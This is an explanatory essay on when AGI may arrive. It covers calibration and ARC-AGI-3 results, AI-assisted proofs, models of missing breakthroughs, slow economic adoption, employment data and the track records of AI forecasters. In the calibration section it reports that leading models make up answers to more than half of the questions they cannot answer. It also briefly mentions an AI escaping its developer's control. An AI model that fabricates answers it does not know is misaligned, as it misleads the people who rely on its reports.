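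A reliable reasoner gets the right answer consistently, including on unusual cases. A well-calibrated one also accurately estimates how likely it is to be wrong, which matters more as projects get longer. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step of a 200-step project, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If it corrects none of its mistakes, it will succeed only 13% of the time. If it notices and corrects nine out of ten, it will succeed 82% of the time.

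The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures one part of calibration with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. It takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If each model failed on 40 of 100 questions, Astra would give about 24 wrong answers and Argon about two.

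Marcus's complaint still applies to some of the best models, which made up answers to more than half of the questions they couldn't answer correctly. Most employers would not accept that from a person. But the differences between the four models are evidence against the idea that present methods can't fix the problem. All four were built in broadly the same way, so the differences probably come largely from what each developer chose to reward in training.

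The guessing rate should be read alongside accuracy, because a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. AA-Omniscience is also a narrow test of factual recall. It doesn't measure whether an agent three weeks into a project can notice that an assumption from the first day was wrong, which such an agent needs to do. Marcus's claim would be seriously weakened if a leading model kept its guessing rate at a few percent, answered as many questions correctly as its rivals, and reported flaws in its own long projects just as reliably.

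### Unfamiliar problems

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, distinguishes skill from intelligence. A system can become skilled at almost anything with enough practice data, so skill alone reveals little about how it would cope with something new. The ARC Prize organisation, which runs the tests, therefore defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised a similar worry in November 2025, telling Patel that models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

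ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple games on a coloured grid. The player sees the grid and the permitted moves but has to discover the rules and the goal by experiment. People can solve every game. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and scores AI systems partly on how many actions they need compared with the typical person who finished each level.

Results depend heavily on the harness, the software that runs the model and manages its memory. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. A provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from move to move and compresses long histories. The table gives scores on games that ARC Prize does not publish. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the early figures, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal,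 2026) is the source for the December ones.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Best at launch | 0.51% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Of the four gaps, this one has the worst result for the sceptics. GPT-6 Astra with the adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

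ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness. The adapter seems to allow a fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning between moves. The gap between the columns is still relevant to continual learning, because it shows how much worse the models do when they have to decide for themselves what to write down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July, with no change to the model.

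Some of the strong results come from outside the largest companies. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open-source model that ran on a single graphics card without internet access. The system's agents were not trained on the test games. They recorded confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files as they played, and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Faisal reports that the winning score in the annual competition on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026.

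Chollet's side can still reasonably reply that ARC-AGI-3 is a limited test. ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and the games are small closed worlds with definite goals. Developers can also practise on similar games once a test is public, so it measures novelty less well over time. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test how well AI creates new ideas rather than applies known ones. If AI also matches people on that test within months, it will be hard to argue that present methods can't handle novelty.

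### What the proofs of 2026 show

In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859.

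These proofs refute the strongest version of the sceptical case, in which language models only rearrange what people have already written, because nobody had written these proofs before. They also show that an unreliable reasoner can produce reliable results if something catches its errors. *Why would you ruin your career?*, a *Live Science* article from September, reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, or roughly a century of continuous work by one agent. Most of that work could have been wrong without harming the result, because a computer checked the final proof.

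Few jobs offer such a check. Mathematicians had already stated both problems exactly, everyone agreed on what would count as a solution, and the requirements stayed fixed throughout. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team thinks AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests the same is true of programming. But models did badly in METR's November trial of AI-designed evaluations, where people had to judge the results.

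It is also unclear how much of the invention came from AI. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method for Navier–Stokes after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important part of the idea. A mathematician also worked with the model throughout its work on the Riemann hypothesis. Neither proof therefore meets Hassabis's demand that AI produce important conjectures of its own.

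Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, counts the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. He looks for evidence in experiments that put AI in charge of a real café and shop, where it has to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. AI's mathematical proofs are very strong evidence of what it can do with a clean problem, but only weak evidence of how it would run the café.

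### From a missing ability to a date

Even if the sceptics are right that something is missing, AGI need not be ten years away, and some of them have never said it was. In his June 2025 essay, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. He argued that seven years is a long time in this field, since GPT-1 had come out only seven years before. He has since brought his forecast for superintelligence forward to 2030.

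Earlier gaps took very different lengths of time to close. On ARC-AGI-3, AI went from near-zero to near-perfect scores in under six months. Reasoning models arrived about a year and a half after GPT-4, although the basic idea, training a model on problems with checkable answers, looks simple in hindsight. Patel counts four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. But catastrophic forgetting has been a known problem for 37 years. Opinions can change even faster than AI's abilities. Wiblin recounts that Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and, two months later, "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession".

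The short waits are probably not typical. Researchers close a gap fastest when they have a test that measures it, and continual learning got good tests only this year. Still, the history rules out any standard waiting time, whether two years or ten.

A simple model shows how a missing breakthrough affects a forecast. It assumes that researchers have the same chance of finding the breakthrough every year, and that AGI arrives as soon as they find it. If several breakthroughs are missing, it assumes that researchers look for all of them at once and that finding one doesn't help with the others. The numbers below are invented.

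| Breakthroughs needed | Median wait for each | Chance of AGI within 3 years | Median for AGI | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 years | 50% | year 3 | year 10 |
| 1 | 10 years | 19% | year 10 | year 33 |
| 4 | 3 years | 6% | year 8 | year 16 |
| 4 | 10 years | 0.1% | year 27 | year 53 |

If AGI depends on a discovery, forecasts should spread in both directions, because the discovery could come within a year or take a generation. A forecaster who thinks AGI requires one more breakthrough, with a median wait of ten years, should still give almost a one-in-five chance that AGI arrives within three years, and a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than 33.

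The third row gives the best argument for a ten-year forecast. If there are four separate gaps, and researchers would probably close each in about three years, the median is eight years, so a sceptic doesn't have to believe that any single gap is especially hard. But this argument depends on the gaps being separate, and the evidence for that is mixed. Better memory took GPT-6 Astra from 62.7% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, so an advance in one ability can largely close the gap in another. However, Gemini 4 Argon guesses far less than GPT-6.2 Astra but scores about 20 points lower on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, so being good at one of these things evidently doesn't make a model good at the rest.

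The model also assumes that research continues at a constant pace. An *AI 2027* co-author told Patel that this was their only serious disagreement. He agreed that continual learning was unsolved, but gave it a 50% chance of being solved by the end of 2028, because he expected automated researchers to find within months what would otherwise take until 2032. This feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, accounted for most of the four-year gap between their dates.

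Patel expects some warning before this gap closes. Companies tend to release new abilities quickly, so he thinks a poor early version of continual learning will be on sale well before a good one. The warning would be much shorter if a company kept the early version for its own research.

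## Why capable AI may take years to change the economy

An AI ability that a company uses only for its own research changes little in the wider economy, and one sold to the public may also change it slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, however fast the models improve. If they are right, a forecast that a laboratory will build AGI in 2028 and a forecast that AI will transform the economy in 2050 could both be correct.

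In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will spread as earlier technologies did, gradually and through the decisions of people and institutions. They present this as their median expectation and put no probabilities on it. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so they don't use the word to mean unimportant.

### Four stages, each with its own speed

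Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its economic effects into four stages, shown here for factory electricity and for AI that writes code.

| Stage | Factory electricity | AI for programming | Main source of delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | The dynamo and the electric motor | A language model that can write code | Research |
| Products | Power and motors that a factory can buy | A code editor built around the model | Making an ability dependable |
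| Adoption | Owners replace steam engines with motors | Programmers learn to use the editor | Habits and training |
| Reorganisation | Owners rebuild factories around production lines | Firms change who decides what to build and who answers for it | Management, contracts and law |

Better models speed up the first row and may do little for the last. AI companies can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day they finish it, but many of those people won't use it. In a 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Usage rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so a better product can sometimes remove a barrier quickly.

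Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could move to harder roads only after the cars had handled easier ones. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra describes two causes of such delays: developers have to wait for real failures to learn from, and people may not want to be test subjects. Doctors have also been cautious. A majority told the American Medical Association that they use AI, but that includes transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

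In his July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) attributes much of the delay to unreliability. His group tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply, while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might get the same 70 tasks out of 100 right every time, and a company could safely hand those over. If it instead had a 30% chance of failing at any of the 100, somebody would have to check them all.

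Even a reliable agent may speed up only part of a job. Narayanan estimates that writing code was perhaps a third of software engineering. The rest is deciding what to build and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. If AI makes the coding ten times faster and changes nothing else, the whole job gets done only about 1.4 times as fast. This limit would no longer apply if AI learned to do the other two thirds.

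### What factories did with electricity

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. A typical factory then had one steam engine, which turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. Owners who switched to electricity often replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shaft, the belts and the building, so they gained little efficiency.

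The large gains came in the 1920s, after engineers had given each machine its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand within reach of the shaft, so owners could arrange them in the order of the work. This required new buildings, and owners had to change how they trained, hired and supervised people because workers on the new lines had more autonomy. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the economic historian Paul David, who found that the benefits of electricity were missing from productivity statistics for nearly 40 years.

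Steam took even longer. An IMF (2025) article cites the historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam noticeably raised British productivity only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. At first, steam-powered industries were too small a part of the economy to have much effect on overall productivity.

These cases show that a useful technology can take decades to produce economic gains, but they don't show that AI will. A factory owner in 1900 had to scrap a building that might have lasted another thirty years, whereas most offices already have the computers and internet connections that AI needs.

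### Jobs, productivity and sales in 2026

Estimates of AI use depend on who is surveyed. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) estimates that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. But in a mid-2025 survey of American adults, 46% reported using language models at work. Both figures can be right, because employees use chatbots that their firms never formally adopted, and the large firms that are more likely to adopt AI also employ more people. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed US executives, concludes that adoption is widespread but shallow. The executives perceived larger productivity gains than the researchers could measure.

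The best evidence that AI has begun to affect jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used monthly records from the payroll company ADP up to September 2025. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for shocks to individual firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady, and employers mainly adjusted the number of jobs rather than pay.

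Brynjolfsson and colleagues updated the paper in August 2026. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that on a simpler measure the gap for young workers widened from about 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. A 19% gap would open if, say, young people's employment grew by 10% in the less exposed occupations and shrank by 11% in the exposed ones, so the figure doesn't mean that AI took the jobs of 19% of young workers.

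The update also gives reasons for caution. The gap narrows after adjusting for education, part of it began before generative AI was widespread, and it is larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't present the gap as proof that AI caused it, and they found no economy-wide loss of jobs.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used US government survey data for June to August 2026 to compare recent graduates with those of earlier summers, older graduates and young people without degrees. They found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates, even when they included people who wanted a job but had dropped out of the official figures. They did find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations that people can do remotely, where AI's effects should appear first.

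The two studies conflict less than they appear to. If a graduate can't get a programming job and works in a restaurant instead, employment falls in an occupation exposed to AI, but unemployment doesn't rise. Surveys of people who have jobs can also easily miss slower hiring, because nobody can report losing a job that was never advertised. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes one such survey, a summer YouGov poll of 1,250 American workers, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 9% credited AI with a promotion.

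US productivity is growing faster than it used to, but AI probably explains little of this so far. Output per hour rose 2.9% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026) by the fund manager GSFM. GSFM attributes much of the rise to companies adding almost no jobs on net in 2025, while spending on data centres raised output without needing much labour. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that most of the pickup predates generative AI.

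Some economists think AI has already begun to raise productivity. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 because firms had reached the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. In a J-curve, firms first spend years on reorganisation that official statistics don't count as output, so measured productivity falls before it rises. A day earlier, Fortune (2026) quoted the economist Torsten Slok as saying that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data."

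If AI were driving productivity growth, industries that use it heavily should be pulling away from the others. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) compares industries by their exposure to AI. Productivity does grow faster in industries such as finance and information, but the trends in high-, medium- and low-exposure industries have been fairly steady over time. The paper concludes that the economy is still building AI infrastructure and that AI's broad effects have yet to appear.

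By contrast, the companies that make AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output, according to Carollo and colleagues. The figures behind the AI Futures Project's revenue method imply that annual revenue at the leading developer has been growing about tenfold a year. Annual sales of $30 billion are equivalent to a thousandth of US GDP, and after two more years at that rate they would be equivalent to a tenth. Growth that fast is unlikely to last, and sales are not the same as GDP, but a trend like this can stay too small to notice in national totals until shortly before it dominates them.

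### A worker who needs no new factory

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI could be a substitute for a worker rather than a new kind of machine. An AI that could do any remote job would use the same email, video calls and shared documents as the person it replaced, so its employer would have little to rebuild. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can eventually do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. Where it can't yet do a task, companies can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings.

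The substitution argument is a stronger reply to the comparison with factories than to the rest of the case for slow adoption. An AI that worked out a firm's unwritten rules and connected itself to the firm's systems would remove many barriers to its own adoption. But current systems learn much less on the job than a good employee does, and even a perfect AI lawyer would need a court's permission to appear. The substitution argument is about AI that doesn't exist yet, so slow adoption of today's AI is poor evidence against it. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, likewise argues that gradual early effects don't show that AI is like past technologies.

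*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy to 2030 under different assumptions about AI, and the outcomes vary very widely. With modest change, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers has no job. The scenarios show what would follow from each assumption and are not forecasts.

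AI companies can avoid most of these delays. The people who build a coding agent can start using it the same day, without a regulator's approval. A program can check much of the agent's work, and a mistake usually wastes computing time rather than harming a patient. By METR's estimate, Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025. That period includes the summer in which Fairlie and Wu found no unusual graduate unemployment.

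Narayanan accepts much of this. He takes seriously the possibility that a company will automate its own AI research, perhaps within a year, but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He even agrees that AI capable of transforming the economy already exists, because he thinks the remaining barriers lie outside the laboratory. He expects those barriers to take a couple of decades to clear. He says the framework holds unless self-improving AI or something similar breaks the pattern.

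### Why economic data come late

For governments, the disagreement about danger is more serious. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from deployment rather than development. This is reasonable for biased hiring software or bad medical advice, but much less convincing for a cyberattack or for an AI that its developer loses control of inside the developer's own data centre. A criminal group can use one working copy of a model without waiting for an industry to reorganise, and it isn't held back by the liability rules that slow down a hospital.

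Suppose that in January 2028 a company has an AI that can do most AI research, and uses it privately until the autumn. Other firms start buying it in 2029, payrolls in the affected occupations fall in 2030, and economists agree on the cause in 2032. These dates are invented, but the delay before economists agree is realistic. Almost four years after the release of ChatGPT, economists with payroll records for millions of people still couldn't say how much of the gap for young workers was due to AI. In this example, a government that waited for a clear effect on employment would learn what the AI could do at least two years late, and might gain nothing from the months when only the company was using it.

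Stable employment and GDP figures also do little to show which AGI forecast is right. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expected the world to look much the same in 2027. Someone who expects automated AI research in 2027 could also expect little change in employment and GDP that year. A sudden fall in office jobs would be strong evidence that AI had become very capable, but the absence of one is weak evidence that it hasn't.

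AI companies have better early evidence. Sarma and colleagues consider how much AI is speeding up AI research to be the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. The companies are best placed to measure this, but each may hesitate to share the results because competitors could learn from them and regulators could act on them.

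## How good the forecasters have been, and what they stand to gain

Outsiders cannot see most of the companies' evidence, so they have to decide how far to trust the people who forecast AGI. They can judge partly by how earlier forecasts turned out. It is too early to check most forecasts of AGI itself, but many forecasts of smaller milestones, such as test scores and the share of code that AI writes, can be checked. Forecasters have overestimated progress on some of these and underestimated it on others.

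### Sixty years of dates for AGI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 forecasts of human-level AI published since 1950. Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year, using the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range. Gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common. The most common prediction, made in 34 of the 95 forecasts, was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. Predicting AI in that period makes a researcher's work look important but is unlikely to be proved wrong before the researcher retires. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

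The paper is best known for claiming that experts' forecasts look just like everyone else's. That claim came from a misread spreadsheet, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains and both authors accept. They took one column for a list of experts, but it recorded how each forecaster had arrived at the date. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, were counted as both experts and non-experts.

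Once Armstrong regrouped the forecasts, AGI researchers turned out to expect AGI sooner than other AI researchers did. They put it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their forecasts and more than 75 years away in 8%. For other AI researchers, the figures were 27% and 23%. AGI researchers may know more, but AI Impacts suggests another explanation, that optimists are more likely to become experts and optimistic forecasts are more likely to be published. A 1970s survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie fits this explanation. He questioned far more computer scientists than had made public forecasts, and most apparently thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, whereas the best-known public forecasts of the period gave earlier dates.

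Fifteen of the 95 forecasts had already failed by 2012, and they gave much the same waiting times as the rest. Until AGI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can fail. A 1970 forecast that AGI was impossible before 2100 could still be badly wrong, but nobody could prove it yet. The failed forecasts therefore show that people have often been overconfident, but not whether today's forecasts are too early or too late.

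Armstrong and Sotala had a better reason for doubt, which the spreadsheet error doesn't affect. Experts judge well when they make similar judgements repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, but AGI forecasters get no such feedback. Progress that takes only money and effort is also much easier to predict than progress that needs a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example. They thought nobody could predict when it would be solved, though they guessed from its age that a solution probably wasn't close. Alpöge and Claude proved it 14 years later. If AGI needs a new idea, sceptics who say it is decades away have the same difficulty predicting when that idea will come as optimists who expect it next year.

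### The tournament of 2022

Forecasts of smaller milestones do provide feedback. The best set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament had 169 participants, some superforecasters and others experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

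Four of those questions were about AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
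| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The median expert had expected the Olympiad gold in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

The same advance in language models lay behind all four failures, so they are not really separate. If they count as one surprise, a reader who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts over the superforecasters on AI questions by about 72% to 28%. That edge is useful, but the superforecasters could still be right about what comes next.

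The experts' lead may also come partly from a general optimism about their own fields. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. The forecasters therefore underestimated AI in particular rather than new technology in general.

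Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters from both groups did no better than two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

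Good short-run forecasters in this tournament disagreed about the long run. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuading others, barely changed the views of either the specialists or the superforecasters.

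### A forecast for December, overtaken in May

The institute's newer panel, surveyed in spring 2026, knew about these surprises, but its forecasts still seem to have been too low. On 20 April, when the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours, the institute asked how long it would be by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

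The experts' forecast amounts to one doubling every seven months, which is close to the average pace since 2019 but less than half the pace since 2024. It was reasonable to guess that the recent pace would slow, but so far it hasn't.

The superforecasters' median forecast was almost certainly too low. After May, the record at 80% success needed to grow by only another 13% to pass it, which would take less than three weeks at the doubling time METR reported in November. Those November results, published by Kinniment and colleagues and METR's latest, do not settle the question directly because their headline figure is for 50% success. The error is weaker evidence about the panel's skill than it looks, because a single unusually strong model accounts for most of it, and ErnestScribbler found that any single horizon is much less certain than the trend.

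Ajeya Cotra made a similar forecast for the 50% horizon in January. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Cotra also gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40 hours. By March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. The November figure of a working week is at the top of that range, so the forecast was low but not unreasonable, since about one result in five should be that high.

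### Radiologists, programmers and Musk

In the famous misses, by contrast, forecasters expected AI to advance faster than it did. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals are still hiring radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more of them in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton has since said that he meant only reading images, which is one part of the job, and that he got the timing wrong.

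Elon Musk, whose AI company makes the Grok models, said in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people within five years. In 2024 he expected it to surpass the smartest human by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he said this would happen by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, so his date was still one or two years away.

Dario Amodei's record is more mixed. In March 2025, he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. That October, Google said AI generated about half of its code, while Amodei said many teams at Anthropic had reached 90%. In September 2026, Kokotajlo told US senators that AI wrote almost all the code at the leading companies. Amodei's prediction was therefore about a year too early for the leading AI companies, and it was wrong for other companies.

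Even when the 90% figure came true, it meant less than many listeners had assumed, because Anthropic still employs engineers, and by most estimates they work two to four times faster with AI. At Davos, Amodei forecast that AI would do all of software developers' work within a year, by January 2027. That forecast also looks too early, because OpenAI's agents complete less than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

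The records of three well-known people don't show how often company heads and scientists get dates wrong. Journalists remember spectacular failures, whereas the tournament's organisers scored every question that came due. Still, the errors seem to follow a pattern, since the forecasts that proved too slow were about tests with checkable answers, while Hinton's and Amodei's were about jobs. A reader could fairly expect test scores to rise sooner than forecast and employment to change later, even when both forecasts come from the same person.

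### Out to 2030 and back

Most public forecasters give a date only once, but Daniel Kokotajlo has published enough revisions to show how his forecasts have changed. The table lists his median dates for the Automated Coder and for AGI, by which he means TED-AI. The August date for the Automated Coder comes from the uplift method, and the November entries are forecasts he shares with his co-authors.

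| When he made the forecast | Automated Coder | AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| While drafting *AI 2027* | | 2027 |
| April 2025, on publication | | 2028 |
| End of 2025 | late 2029 | about 2030 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | |
| August 2026 | October 2027 | November 2028 |
| November 2026 | by the end of 2027 | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

In January 2026, Kokotajlo's own median forecast for AGI was still about 2030. Some press reports that month gave 2034 as his group's new date, and readers took this to mean that he had added seven years to his AGI forecast. The 2034 figure came from the group's model and referred to superintelligence, not AGI.

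The AI Futures Project said it made the April revision because METR had improved its test, new models had kept to the fast trend, and Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from five and a half months to four. He had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This threshold was his personal judgement, unlike the measurements, which were public. At a four-month doubling time, lowering the threshold alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the whole revision.

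The median moved out by three years and back again within two years, which shows that forecasters never knew the date to within a year or two. Anyone who planned around one of those medians would have had to redo the plan several times. The revisions were reasonable, since forecasters who pay attention to new evidence will usually have to change their estimates.

Like him, Amodei, the Metaculus community and the forecaster Peter Wildeford pushed their dates later during 2025, but most revisions in early 2026 moved dates earlier. Over a longer period, forecasts have also moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues note that the median answer in the large survey of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and they regard similar shifts in surveys, prediction markets and models as a stronger signal than any one of them alone. This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of methods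 suggests, because everyone is reacting to the same few model releases. The survey's median also can't have been very informative if it moved by 13 years in one year.

### Grading *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared specific predictions from their own scenario, *AI 2027*, with what happened, using measures such as benchmark scores, computing power and revenue. They scored each measure by its pace relative to the scenario, so 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. The overall figure was about 65% in February and rose to about 75% after more data came in. In August they gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

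Most of the events the scenario described also happened on schedule, including those in its section on the automation of coding in early 2026. Its least accurate numerical prediction was how much the public would care about AI. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign of this.

The April 2025 scenario has been impressively accurate for such a detailed forecast. At 75% of the pace it predicted, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November that, if METR's assessment of Anthropic is right, the speedup of AI research by AI is five months ahead of the scenario.

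But *AI 2027*'s authors chose the measures and did the grading. Naam used a different measure and found that the scenario's 80% time horizons are 111 times longer than those OpenAI found for its own internal work, and 114 times longer than Google's. Both assessments could be accurate, because many of the authors' measures come from benchmarks and company accounts, while Naam's comes from tasks that employees wanted done. *AI 2027* is worth taking seriously on next year's benchmark scores, but it has earned less trust on how soon AI will do a researcher's job.

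It is also unclear whether the *AI 2027* group's models deserve more trust than its members' instincts. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) concluded from several case studies that models generally beat expert judgement. When *AI 2027* came out, the group's model forecast a superhuman coder at the end of 2028, but Lifland overruled it and gave a median of 2030. In August 2026, Lifland thought that instinct had been sounder than the model. But by November, Lifland expected a milestone harder than a superhuman coder to be reached in 2027.

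### What a motive does to testimony

Almost everyone who forecasts when AGI will arrive has something to gain from the answer. Early dates help AI companies raise money and recruit staff, and help Nvidia sell chips. Groups that campaign for a pause need people to believe that time is short, and Lifland and colleagues published their 2027 forecast in a post that also called for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. Skeptics also have a stake. LeCun's company needs investors who doubt that language models will reach AGI first, and Gary Marcus has argued for years that deep learning will fall short, so his reputation would suffer if it succeeded.

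A forecaster's motives affect how strongly a forecast counts as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company is within three years of AGI, and its chief executive says that it is. If the executive would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 30% of the time when it wasn't, the reader's estimate should rise to 56%. If pressure from investors means the executive would also say so 80% of the time when it wasn't true, the estimate should rise only to 33%. The claim could still be true, but the executive's statement would be very weak evidence for it.

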